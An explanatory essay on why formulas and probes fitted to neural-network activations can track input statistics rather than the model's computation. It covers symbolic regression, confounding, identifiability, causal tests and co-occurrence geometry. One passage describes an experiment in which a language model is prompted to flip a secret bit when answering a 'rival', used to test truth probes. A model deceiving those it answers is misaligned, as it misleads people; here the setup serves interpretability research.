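# Fitted formulas that track input statistics rather than the model's own computation

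## What does a formula fitted to a network's activations claim?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. It is made up of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. In symbols, the input x serves as a⁽⁰⁾, each layer computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last layer's activations are the output. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all the activations, but it is harder to tell what they represent, if anything, because no engineer chose them and they carry no labels.

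To fit a formula, a researcher runs the network on a collection of inputs, the analysis set, and records some activation for each input. The researcher also lists named properties of those inputs, such as a distance, a date or a count, and then looks for an equation that turns the properties into the activation. A short equation that fits closely predicts the activation on those inputs, but this doesn't show that the network computes the equation, because the values can match for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing the hypotheses. A fitted formula is one of these hypotheses, and it still needs testing however closely it fits.

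### Probes, R² and held-out data

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it, so the stream is the natural place to look for what one layer passes to later ones.

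The simplest tool for examining a network's activations is a probe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe it as a simple function, typically linear, that researchers train on those activations to predict a property a person can interpret. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract properties such as sentence length or syntactic category from a layer. Probes and fitted formulas both measure an association, though a fitted formula usually predicts an activation from properties rather than a property from activations.

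The usual measure of fit is R², the share of an activation's variance that the formula predicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

A perfect formula has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. R² is negative if the formula predicts worse than the average does. For example, if an activation takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on three new inputs and the formula predicts 3, 2 and 1, the squared errors add up to 8 and the squared deviations from the average add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

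A flexible enough formula can match the noise in any finite sample, so researchers fit it on one part of the data and compute R² on the rest, the held-out data. A formula that matches only noise will score poorly there. But if the researcher splits a single collection at random, both parts share the collection's correlations, and a formula that depends on them will still score well.

### How symbolic regression finds an equation

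In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation and the computer then fits the constants. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches over possible forms. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program that searches by imitating natural selection.

PySR stores each candidate equation as a tree of operators, variables and constants. An equation's complexity is by default the number of nodes in its tree, so x₀·x₀ + cos(x₃) has complexity 6. The search begins with several populations of small random equations. PySR holds a tournament among a dozen or so equations from one population, which the fittest usually wins. Fitness depends on error, with a penalty for equations whose complexity is already common in the population. PySR then copies the winner and mutates the copy by changing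 a constant, replacing a plus with a times, adding a node or deleting a branch. Occasionally it exchanges branches between two winners instead. The new equation replaces the oldest member of the population rather than the worst, which keeps the search from converging too early on one kind of equation.

After many such rounds, the program simplifies the equations algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It simplifies only occasionally because a redundant expression can be close to a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but it is one mutation away from x·x − x·y.

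PySR returns a list, with the most accurate equation it found at each complexity. An example in the PySR quickstart guide uses 100 made-up data points with five variables, where the true relation is y = 2.5382·cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. The search printed the following equations (constants rounded here):

| Complexity | Equation | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.43 | 42.354 | 0 |
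| 3 | x₀² | 3.437 | 1.256 |
| 5 | x₀² − 0.281 | 3.358 | 0.012 |
| 6 | x₀² + cos(x₃) | 1.368 | 0.898 |
| 8 | x₀² + 2.457·cos(x₃) | 0.246 | 0.857 |
| 10 | x₀² + 2.538·(cos(x₃) − 0.197) | 0.000 | infinite |

The score in the last column puts a price on length. For each equation it is the drop in the logarithm of the error since the previous row, divided by the added complexity:

score = −ln(errorⱼ / errorⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁).

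Replacing the constant 4.43 with x₀² adds two nodes and cuts the error from 42.354 to 3.437, so the score is ln(42.354/3.437)/2 = 1.256. Adding the constant −0.281 takes two more nodes and barely reduces the error.

The score alone can favour an equation that is far too crude. If the search had stopped at complexity 8, the highest score would belong to x₀², which leaves out the cosine. PySR's default setting, described in its *API Reference*, guards against this by considering only equations whose error is within 1.5 times that of the most accurate one, and picking the highest-scoring equation among those. In this example, it would pick the equation with complexity 8.

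Two features of this procedure matter for anyone who applies it to a neural network. First, a formula's length depends on which operators the user allows. The quickstart search allowed the cosine; without it, the same relation would have needed a clumsy approximation. Cranmer defends this freedom, arguing that the simplest expression is the one its user finds most interpretable. That seems right for discovering laws in a particular science, but the freedom makes a formula's brevity weak evidence about the network. Second, neither the error nor the score refers to the network. PySR receives a table of input columns and a target column, and would treat the target the same way if it contained river levels.

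### A success: force laws in a graph network

People trust such formulas partly because the method has worked. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated groups of four or eight particles under known laws, including those for springs, electric charges and attractions that fall off as 1/r or 1/r². They then trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration.

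A graph network of this kind has two parts, a message function and a node function. The message function takes the properties of two particles and produces a vector, the message from one to the other. The network adds up all the messages that arrive at a particle, and the node function uses the sum and the particle's own properties to predict its acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. Forces act between pairs of particles, and the sum of the forces on a particle determines its acceleration.

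If the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, and a message has as many components as the force has dimensions, then every message is the true force after a linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation or a stretch. To see why, let eₖ be the message from neighbour k, fₖ the true force from that neighbour and φ the node function, with mass ignored. With one neighbour, φ(eₖ) = fₖ. With several, φ(Σeₖ) = Σfₖ. Together these give φ(Σeₖ) = Σφ(eₖ), so φ must be linear in the messages. Because messages and forces have the same number of components, φ also has an inverse, which gives each message as a linear function of the true force.

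To see whether trained networks behave this way, Cranmer and colleagues varied the messages. One version had 100 unrestricted components. Another had only two or three, to match the dimensions of the simulation. A third had 100 components and a penalty that pushed unneeded ones towards zero. (A fourth, with a different penalty, gave middling results.) They took the components with the highest variance, fitted them with linear combinations of the true forces, and also measured how well each network predicted accelerations. Each cell gives the R² of the messages, then the network's prediction error:

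| Simulation (2D) | 100 components | Two components | 100 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.032 / 0.047 | 1.000 / 0.046 | 1.000 / 0.045 |
| 1/r² attraction | 0.004 / 1.6 | 0.993 / 1.6 | 0.990 / 1.2 |
| Charges | 0.016 / 49 | 0.947 / 50 | 0.004 / 52 |

The fits in the middle column are about as good as such fits get. The networks in the spring row predict almost equally well, but their R² ranges from 0.032 to 1.000, so we can't infer what a given activation holds from how well the network predicts. The low R² doesn't prove that the unrestricted network lacks the forces, either. By the algebra above, if a network predicts well, it should still be possible to read the force linearly from all 100 components together, even if the few with the highest variance don't capture it.

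Symbolic regression, with an earlier program called Eureqa, then recovered equations from single message components. For the two-dimensional spring it found

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the displacements between the particles and r is their distance. Grouping terms gives roughly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), the pull of a spring with natural length 1 measured along a slanted axis. The formula for the three-dimensional 1/r² attraction was (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)·m₂/r³, which has the mass of the sending particle but not of the receiving one. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, met the same gap when they repeated the experiment, and explain it: the message function can just as well compute accelerations and leave the node function to add them up. So even here, the word "force" goes slightly beyond what the fit settles.

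The 2020 paper also has an example with no known law. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network to predict how dense the surroundings of a dark matter clump are, leaving out the densest 20% of clumps, and extracted a formula from it. On the training data, the network's average error was 0.0634 and the formula's was 0.0811. On the clumps left out, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.0892. This is an impressive result for astrophysics, but it is evidence against the formula as a description of the network, because with errors that far apart the two must be giving different answers on the dense clumps. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data. A formula that predicts the data better than the network it came from can, for that reason, be a less accurate description of the network.

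### Three claims in one fit

A close fit tends to persuade people of three things at once. To distinguish them, suppose a network quotes prices for shipping parcels, and the formula "three times the parcel's weight" fits one of its activations on last year's parcels with an R² of 0.98.

*Prediction* is the claim that the formula gives the activation on inputs like those in the recorded data. That data can establish the claim, provided the R² is computed on held-out parcels.

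*Dependence* is the claim that the activation would follow the formula if someone changed the variable in it. Last year's heavy parcels were mostly large, so an activation that seems to follow weight may actually follow volume. If replacing feathers with lead in the same box doesn't change the activation, the formula has the wrong variable.

*Use* is the claim that later layers compute with the quantity. Testing this requires overwriting the activation with its value for a heavier parcel and checking whether the price changes as it should. Neither dependence nor use implies the other, because an activation might track weight perfectly without affecting the price, or affect the price while tracking volume.

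Joshi, Mueller and colleagues formalise these distinctions in *Position* (February 2026), a paper on causality and generalisation. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates what one can learn by observing, by intervening, and by asking what would have happened in a particular case. Their running example is a language model that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations h help predict whether the model refuses, then p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), and one may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could influence both the activations and the refusal. Showing that it does requires evidence of the form p(refusal | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means that the researcher has set the activations to h̃.

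In these terms, prediction is on the observational rung. Testing dependence requires intervening on the input, and testing use requires intervening on the activation. A claim about a single case, such as that the network would have refused this prompt if the activation had been different, also requires a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes.

Researchers sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the reported method justified. As they note, this figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false results, because they judged a claim's strength largely by its verb, and words like "encodes" are partly a habit of the field. Loose wording can still mislead a reader who sees only the formula and the verb used to describe it.

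The graph network looks like an unusually strong case by these standards. Its simulations started from random positions, velocities, masses and charges, so other variables had little chance to correlate with the true one. Its design also largely settles whether the network uses the fitted quantity, because a particle's neighbours can affect its predicted acceleration only through the summed messages. When each message has two components, all of the neighbours' influence has to pass through two numbers. Language models have neither advantage, because many properties of ordinary text vary together and a wide residual stream leaves many routes from input to output. Tan and colleagues warn that without a suitable architecture a network may spread one function over several components, so that a formula fitted to any one of them captures only part of the function.

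### Two senses of "input statistics"

When a formula fits without describing the network's computation, the usual suspect is the statistics of the inputs. That phrase covers two different things.

One problem is correlation between variables in the analysis set. Weight and volume were correlated in last year's parcels, so a formula using either would have fitted. This problem comes from the researcher's choice of inputs, and including small heavy parcels and large light ones can remove it.

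The other is a regularity of the training data that the network has stored in its weights. Li and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, vectors that represent words. Directions among these vectors can match the relation between a country and its capital. Plain counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear version of the same relations, and simple projections of those counts do nearly as well as GloVe, a well-known embedding method, so the match need not come from sophisticated computation. They therefore count a world model (a simple internal picture of whatever produced the data) as learned only if no comparably simple function can read it directly from the input.

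Testing a formula on new inputs helps much less with language models. Training a model to predict text encourages it to store which words tend to occur together, and that information is available on every prompt. A formula fitted to the model's activations may therefore hold on new data and describe something the model does encode, even if the model uses that information only to determine which words belong together and never performs the calculation in the formula.

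## How can a formula fit well and still name the wrong variable?

In the parcel example, a formula in terms of weight fitted an activation that may have followed volume. How well such a formula fits, and how badly it fails later, depends on how closely the two variables move together in the analysis set. The full arithmetic follows for two cases, one where the variables are strongly correlated and one where they always move together.

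### Correlated variables

Suppose each input has two properties, x₁ and x₂, which both follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.95. The activation is h = x₁, and x₂ plays no part in it. A researcher who hasn't thought of x₁ regresses h on x₂.

The best slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of x₂. With variances of 1, the covariance equals the correlation:

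slope = Cov(x₁, x₂) / Var(x₂) = 0.95 / 1 = 0.95.

The means are 0, so the intercept is 0 and the fitted formula is 0.95x₂. Its mean squared error is

E[(x₁ − 0.95x₂)²] = 1 − 2(0.95)(0.95) + 0.95² = 0.0975.

The variance of h is 1, so R² = 1 − 0.0975 = 0.9025. Many researchers would be pleased with that.

If we raise x₂ by 1 in a single input and hold x₁ fixed, the formula predicts that h will rise by 0.95, but h doesn't change. On new inputs where x₁ and x₂ are independent, their covariance is 0, so the middle term of the error disappears, leaving 1 + 0.9025 = 1.9025, and R² = 1 − 1.9025 = −0.9025. The formula does worse than always predicting the average of h because its predictions still vary with x₂, which is no longer related to h.

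The same algebra covers the cases in between. If the correlation is ρ in the analysis set and ρ′ in the new data, then R² = 2ρρ′ − ρ², which reaches 0 when the correlation falls to half its old value. With ρ = 0.95 and ρ′ = 0.5, R² is 0.0475.

A larger sample from the original source wouldn't help, since it would only estimate the slope of 0.95 more precisely. Adding x₁ to the list of variables would help, because a regression on both gives x₁ a coefficient of 1 and x₂ a coefficient of 0. But this requires accurate measurements of x₁. If people have to judge x₁, such as how polite a sentence is, the recorded value will contain some error. With an error variance of s², the recorded x₁ predicts h with an R² of 1/(1 + s²), so x₂, the wrong variable, fits better once s² exceeds about 0.108.

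Correlations like this are common in text. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for category may be detecting the specific word instead. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, encountered the same problem with sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise whole sentences. They asked whether an embedding encodes the number of propositions, or minimal separate claims, that human annotators find in the sentence. Longer sentences contain more propositions, so a probe that had picked up only length would seem to count propositions. On their test sentences, token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the human count, higher than that of two of their three probes.

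They therefore removed what length predicts and looked at the remainder. The correlation for CPIDR, a rule-based proposition counter, fell from 0.659 to −0.179, while the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. They also compared 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions. The probes ordered 67–71% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. So the embeddings hold some information beyond length, but matching on length can't show whether it is the number of propositions or another correlate, such as the number of commas.

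### Variables that never come apart

In the correlated case, the formula left almost 10% of the variance unexplained, which might have made someone suspicious. The second example leaves nothing.

Suppose every prompt opens with two fixed tokens and then lists k items of three tokens each. The last token's position is then t = 3k + 2. The activation there is h = 0.1t, so it follows position. But substituting for t gives

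h = 0.1(3k + 2) = 0.3k + 0.2,

and a researcher who has recorded only the number of items will find a perfect fit.

| Prompt | Items k | Position t | Activation 0.1t | Formula 0.3k + 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 14 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Six filler tokens added | 4 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Only the last row shows that the formula has the wrong variable.

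Recording both variables doesn't help this time. Since t − 3k − 2 is 0 on every ordinary prompt, adding any multiple of it doesn't change the fit there, so h = 0.1t + c(t − 3k − 2) fits perfectly for every c. Setting c to 0 gives the position formula, and setting it to −0.1 gives the count formula. Setting it to −0.05 gives 0.05t + 0.15k + 0.1, which equals 1.7 on the prompt with filler. A common kind of regression, which rescales its variables to equal spread and penalizes large coefficients, would produce something very close to this last formula. It would attribute h equally to position and count, although count contributes nothing.

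A recent experiment has the same structure. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, trained probes on a prompt's last token to predict how many times a word appears in a list. The 13 prompts had between 3 and 15 copies of the word. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, R² was −0.17 at the embedding layer and above 0.99 at every later layer. But each extra copy moved the last token one position later, so a probe that read position would have scored just as well. Llama models bring in position only through attention, so neither count nor position is available at the embedding layer, and the low score there can't show which one the probes read.

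Venkatesh concludes that the model has the correct count and that a later component overwrites it with a wrong answer. The model does give wrong answers, but the probes may have been tracking the length of the prompt instead of the count. Putting filler of varying length before the list would show which one they track.

### What no fit can decide

Suppose two functions f and g have the same value at every input in the analysis set S. Any measure of fit compares a formula's values on S with the recorded activations, so f and g get the same squared error, R² and score on any other such measure. If the fitting procedure selects one over the other, the choice depends on something other than fit, such as the list of variables or a penalty on large coefficients.

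The same problem arises when f and g are nearly equal on S. If their root-mean-square difference on S is at most ε, their root-mean-square errors also differ by at most ε, so when ε is small, a little noise can change which formula fits better.

Tests on known equations show how often a near-perfect fit comes without the right formula. *SRCO* (2026) reports such tests for three symbolic regression programs on 120 equations from physics:

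| Program | R² above 0.999 | Exact formula recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Operon | 58.2% | 39.8% |
| PySR | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| E2E | 15.0% | 2.7% |

On at least 18% of the problems, Operon fitted the data almost perfectly with a formula that wasn't the true one. Some of these misses may be harmless, since deleting terms with tiny coefficients raised exact recovery from 23.3% to 28.3% for the paper's own method.

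Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the answers to many common questions about neural networks are not identifiable, and that explanations which fit equally well can differ by any amount on unseen data. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method can't recover either one separately.

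The remedy is to add inputs on which f and g differ. In the counting example, one prompt with filler is enough to reject the count formula. Even a complete set of inputs determines only which function an activation is, not the steps the network uses to compute it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied a tiny network trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are only four possible inputs, yet several incompatible algorithms matched the network's workings, and each could be located in more than one part of the network.

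### Why held-out data doesn't catch the error

Held-out data exposes a formula that has only matched noise, because the noise differs in new points, but it doesn't expose one that names the wrong variable, because the correlations between variables stay the same. If a researcher splits 1,000 ordinary counting prompts at random, t = 3k + 2 holds in both halves, and the count formula scores an R² of 1 on each. In the correlated example, the held-out R² will be close to 0.9025 however many inputs there are. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) states the general machine learning principle that predictions on samples from the original distribution can't distinguish between functions that are all near-optimal on it.

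*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how large the hidden disagreement can be. In its experiment, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit (0 or 1), which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always equal, so a probe fitted only on ally prompts could be tracking either.

Jayabahu compared two such probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted under the same wording of the instructions and one under a different wording. Both classified every held-out ally prompt correctly. Jayabahu then tested both on the same rival prompts, where the true bit and the expected answer are opposites. Given one prompt with each value of the bit, one probe ranked the pair correctly 98.6% of the time and the other 8.0%, a difference that no one could have predicted from the ally data.

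Held-out data can fail to reveal even overfitting if information from it leaks into the fit. Li, Wu and Cui retracted a pilot study of 48 sentences because they had used the evaluation sentences to rescale the embeddings, which let the probe effectively memorise the answers it was supposed to predict. In the pilot, a 2021 embedding model appeared to hold little information about proposition counts and a modern one much more. With 5,062 training sentences and a separate test set, the older model did at least as well as the modern one on most measures.

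Testing a formula on data from a different source reveals more, but a bad score can have several causes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets and fitted a probe for nesting depth. The probe's R² was 0.44 on familiar strings and −1.00 on more deeply nested ones, although its predictions for the deeper strings still correlated with the true depth at 0.38. The average depth had risen from about 1 to about 5, and Sharma and colleagues attribute the negative score to that change of scale. Testing whether a formula names the wrong variable requires inputs that break the specific correlation suspected of producing the good fit.

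### Why the shorter formula may be the wrong one

When several formulas fit, symbolic regression favours the shortest. In PySR's default count, 0.1t has three nodes and 0.3k + 0.2 has five, so in the example above the favoured formula happens to be the true one.

Now suppose that the activation actually follows the number of items, so that h = 0.3k + 0.2. The data from ordinary prompts stay the same, so the search still finds both formulas and selects 0.1t, which is now wrong. Each formula has the same length whichever variable the network follows, so comparing their lengths can't show which one it follows. The lengths also depend on how the researcher defines the variables. If position is counted from the first item instead of the start of the prompt, the position formula becomes 0.1u + 0.2, where u = t − 2, and is no longer shorter than the item formula.

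A preference for simple terms can also remove the correct term before fitting begins. *AutoSINDy* (2026) describes a method for finding the equations of systems that change over time. The method goes through candidate terms from simple to complex and discards any that correlates too strongly with a term it has already accepted. This makes the later fit more stable, but the method will discard a complicated true term if a simpler one tracks it closely.

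Preferring short formulas still helps prevent overfitting, because a formula with few constants can't easily fit noise. But a trained network doesn't necessarily compute the formula that is shortest in the terms the researcher chose.

### Searching many formulas

In the cases so far, the wrong variable has had a real correlation with the right one. A large enough search will also find variables that fit well but have no connection to the activation.

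Suppose a researcher records an activation on 20 inputs and compares it with an unrelated variable, both normally distributed. The R² will reach 0.46 by chance in about one in 1,000 comparisons. With 1,000 unrelated variables, the probability that at least one reaches 0.46 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 5,000, it is over 99%. The candidates in a symbolic search overlap heavily, so they count as fewer independent comparisons, but a search may try millions of them.

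Searches also produce many competing formulas. *Neural Network-Guided Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Descriptor Discovery in Perovskite Catalysts* (2025) ran one program under 432 different settings on the same data and got 432 different formulas. The researchers examined 12 of them and judged four physically sensible. They could use chemistry to reject the rest, but someone studying an activation rarely has a theory of what it should be.

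Fresh held-out data removes most chance matches, since a coincidence on 20 inputs rarely repeats on the next 20. It protects less if the researcher scores thousands of formulas on the same held-out set and keeps the best, because some can match that set by chance too. Another check is to compare with an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues found significant correlations with the sentiment of film reviews even in an untrained network.

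### A correct formula for an idle activation

A formula can also name the right variable and still be no guide to what the network does. Consider a network with activations h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ and output

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂.

The formula h₁ = x₁ is exact. It holds on new inputs, and changing x₁ alone changes h₁ by the same amount. But overwriting h₁ with any value leaves the output at 2x₂, so h₁ contributes nothing to it. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.95, as before, h₁ still predicts the output with an R² of 0.9025.

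In this network, the zero outgoing weight shows that the activation is idle, but an activation can also be idle when its outgoing weights are large. A language model's last step turns a score zᵢ for each possible next token into a probability, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If an activation adds the same amount to every score, it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change.

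Trained networks can carry information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from one of these models with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information probably came from the models' initial word embeddings, since accuracy fell to about 60% when a model of the same type, trained on the full data, started from random embeddings.

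Showing that a model doesn't use an activation requires editing it, for instance with an interchange intervention. In the bracket networks, Sharma and colleagues deleted directions their probes had found. Removing the two that best encoded the distance between brackets had no measurable effect on accuracy, while removing two random directions lowered it by 0.197 on average. Preventing a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on harder versions of the task.

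The network did use the directions elsewhere, however. When the researchers deleted probe directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 or more. A network can therefore use a quantity at one point but not at another, so a failed edit is evidence only about the point where the researcher made it.

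## Can the statistics of training text produce a clean formula by themselves?

Testing a formula on new inputs can reveal that it uses the wrong variable, but this helps much less if the formula describes a regularity that the model has stored from its training text. Work on calendars and maps derives such a formula from counts of which words occur near each other, and shows how exact it can be.

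### Circles, curves and maps

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched the activations of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for groups of directions that belong together. They plotted each group with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In both models the twelve months lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the seven weekdays. If m is the number of the month, its two coordinates are roughly

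r·cos(2πm/12) and r·sin(2πm/12),

where r is the radius. These are Fourier features, meaning parts of an activation that vary as a sine or cosine of some quantity with a fixed period.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that colour names form a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and that in GPT-2 the years of the twentieth century form a bending curve. Their order along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order. They also showed that the circle of months weaves up and down in a third dimension, which a flat plot hides.

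The best-known result comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the Llama-2 models and recorded the residual stream at each name's last token. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the year of death. On held-out names, probes on the largest model reached an R² of 0.911 for places and 0.835 for year of death. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted these results with the idea that language models learn only "superficial statistics", and concluded that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model.

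They also saw that a probe could predict locations even if the model stored only which country each place is in. The probe could multiply each country's feature by that country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The geography would then be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. For the largest model, leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, where random guessing would give 0.5. They called this weak evidence that the model itself holds some geography.

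### From word counts to vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain all three findings with one property of text. They start with word embeddings because methods such as word2vec learn each word's fixed vector only from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur within a few words of each other. If the two were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The co-occurrence matrix M records the departure from that:

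Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is 0 for two words that occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they occur together more often, and negative if less often. A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance gets (2 − 1)/1.5 = 0.67. This is close to the pair's pointwise mutual information, a more familiar measure that takes the logarithm of the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence, here ln 2 = 0.69.

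An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec's training approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of M, those with the largest eigenvalues. For each of these eigenvectors φ, with eigenvalue λ, word i has the coordinate φᵢ·√|λ| along the corresponding dimension. A 300-dimensional embedding keeps only 300 eigenvectors. The shape that a group of words forms therefore depends on the eigenvectors of a table of counts.

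### Why distance alone gives sines and cosines

For most groups of words, those eigenvectors have to be computed numerically. Months are easier because the strength of association between two months in the text depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and February, for example, have about the same value as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

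If the months are in order, each row of their part of M is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see why, let c_d be the entry for two words d steps apart on a loop of n words, and try the wave vⱼ = e^(2πikj/n), which completes k cycles around the loop. (The complex exponential is a compact way of writing a cosine and a sine together.) Multiplying by M gives

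(Mv)ᵢ = Σ_d c_d·vᵢ₊_d = vᵢ · Σ_d c_d·e^(2πikd/n).

The last sum doesn't depend on i, so M only multiplies the wave by a constant. This happens because a circulant matrix adds up weighted, shifted copies of a vector, and shifting a wave by d steps multiplies it by a constant.

The sum that gives the eigenvalue is the discrete Fourier transform of the list c₀, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁. This transform takes a list of n numbers and measures how much of each wave it contains. (The usual definition has a minus sign in the exponent, which makes no difference here.) Distances on a loop are the same in both directions, so the sine parts cancel and the eigenvalue for k cycles is

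λₖ = Σ_d c_d·cos(2πkd/n).

Four seasons are enough to show the result. Suppose the co-occurrence value is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The row for spring is then 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, and the other rows are shifted copies of it.

| Wave | Spring, summer, autumn, winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
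| One cycle (cosine) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| One cycle (sine) | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Two cycles | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

The first wave gives every season the same coordinate, so it drops out when PCA subtracts the average. The next two have equal eigenvalues, so the seasons spread equally far in both directions. Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by √0.8 puts spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63). The four seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the calculation used only a table of co-occurrence values.

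The last wave, with the smallest eigenvalue, moves spring and autumn up by 0.22 and summer and winter down by the same amount. This bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp, and the months form the same shape in three dimensions. This shape accounts for the weaving that Modell and colleagues had noticed.

Symmetry guarantees waves, but not that the circle will be the main pattern. Suppose the attraction were 1 between a season and itself, 0.2 between neighbours and 0.5 between opposites. The two one-cycle waves that form the circle would each have an eigenvalue of 0.5, while the two-cycle wave would have 1.1. The main pattern would then be two clusters, spring with autumn and summer with winter. The circle is the main pattern in real text because attraction falls smoothly with distance, which gives slow waves the largest eigenvalues.

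### Months, years and states in real text

Karkada and colleagues counted about 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. The attraction between two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. Taking the Fourier transform of an exponential shows that, on a long loop, the wave with k cycles has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσk)²), where σ is the one constant that sets how fast attraction falls.

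Years need a different calculation because 1700 and 2020 aren't neighbours. With open ends, the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The two leading ones trace an open curve, and the faster ones add ripples to it. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks down there.

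The researchers plotted the predicted shapes beside the Wikipedia embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. The three look alike for both months and years, though this comparison is mostly by eye. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute size, because it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while about half are negative in the Wikipedia data. Gemma's activations also contain patterns unrelated to time. For example, Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations.

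For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that attraction depends only on the distance between two states' centres, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and similar patterns appear in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma. For Gemma, the researchers first had to drop the strongest component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

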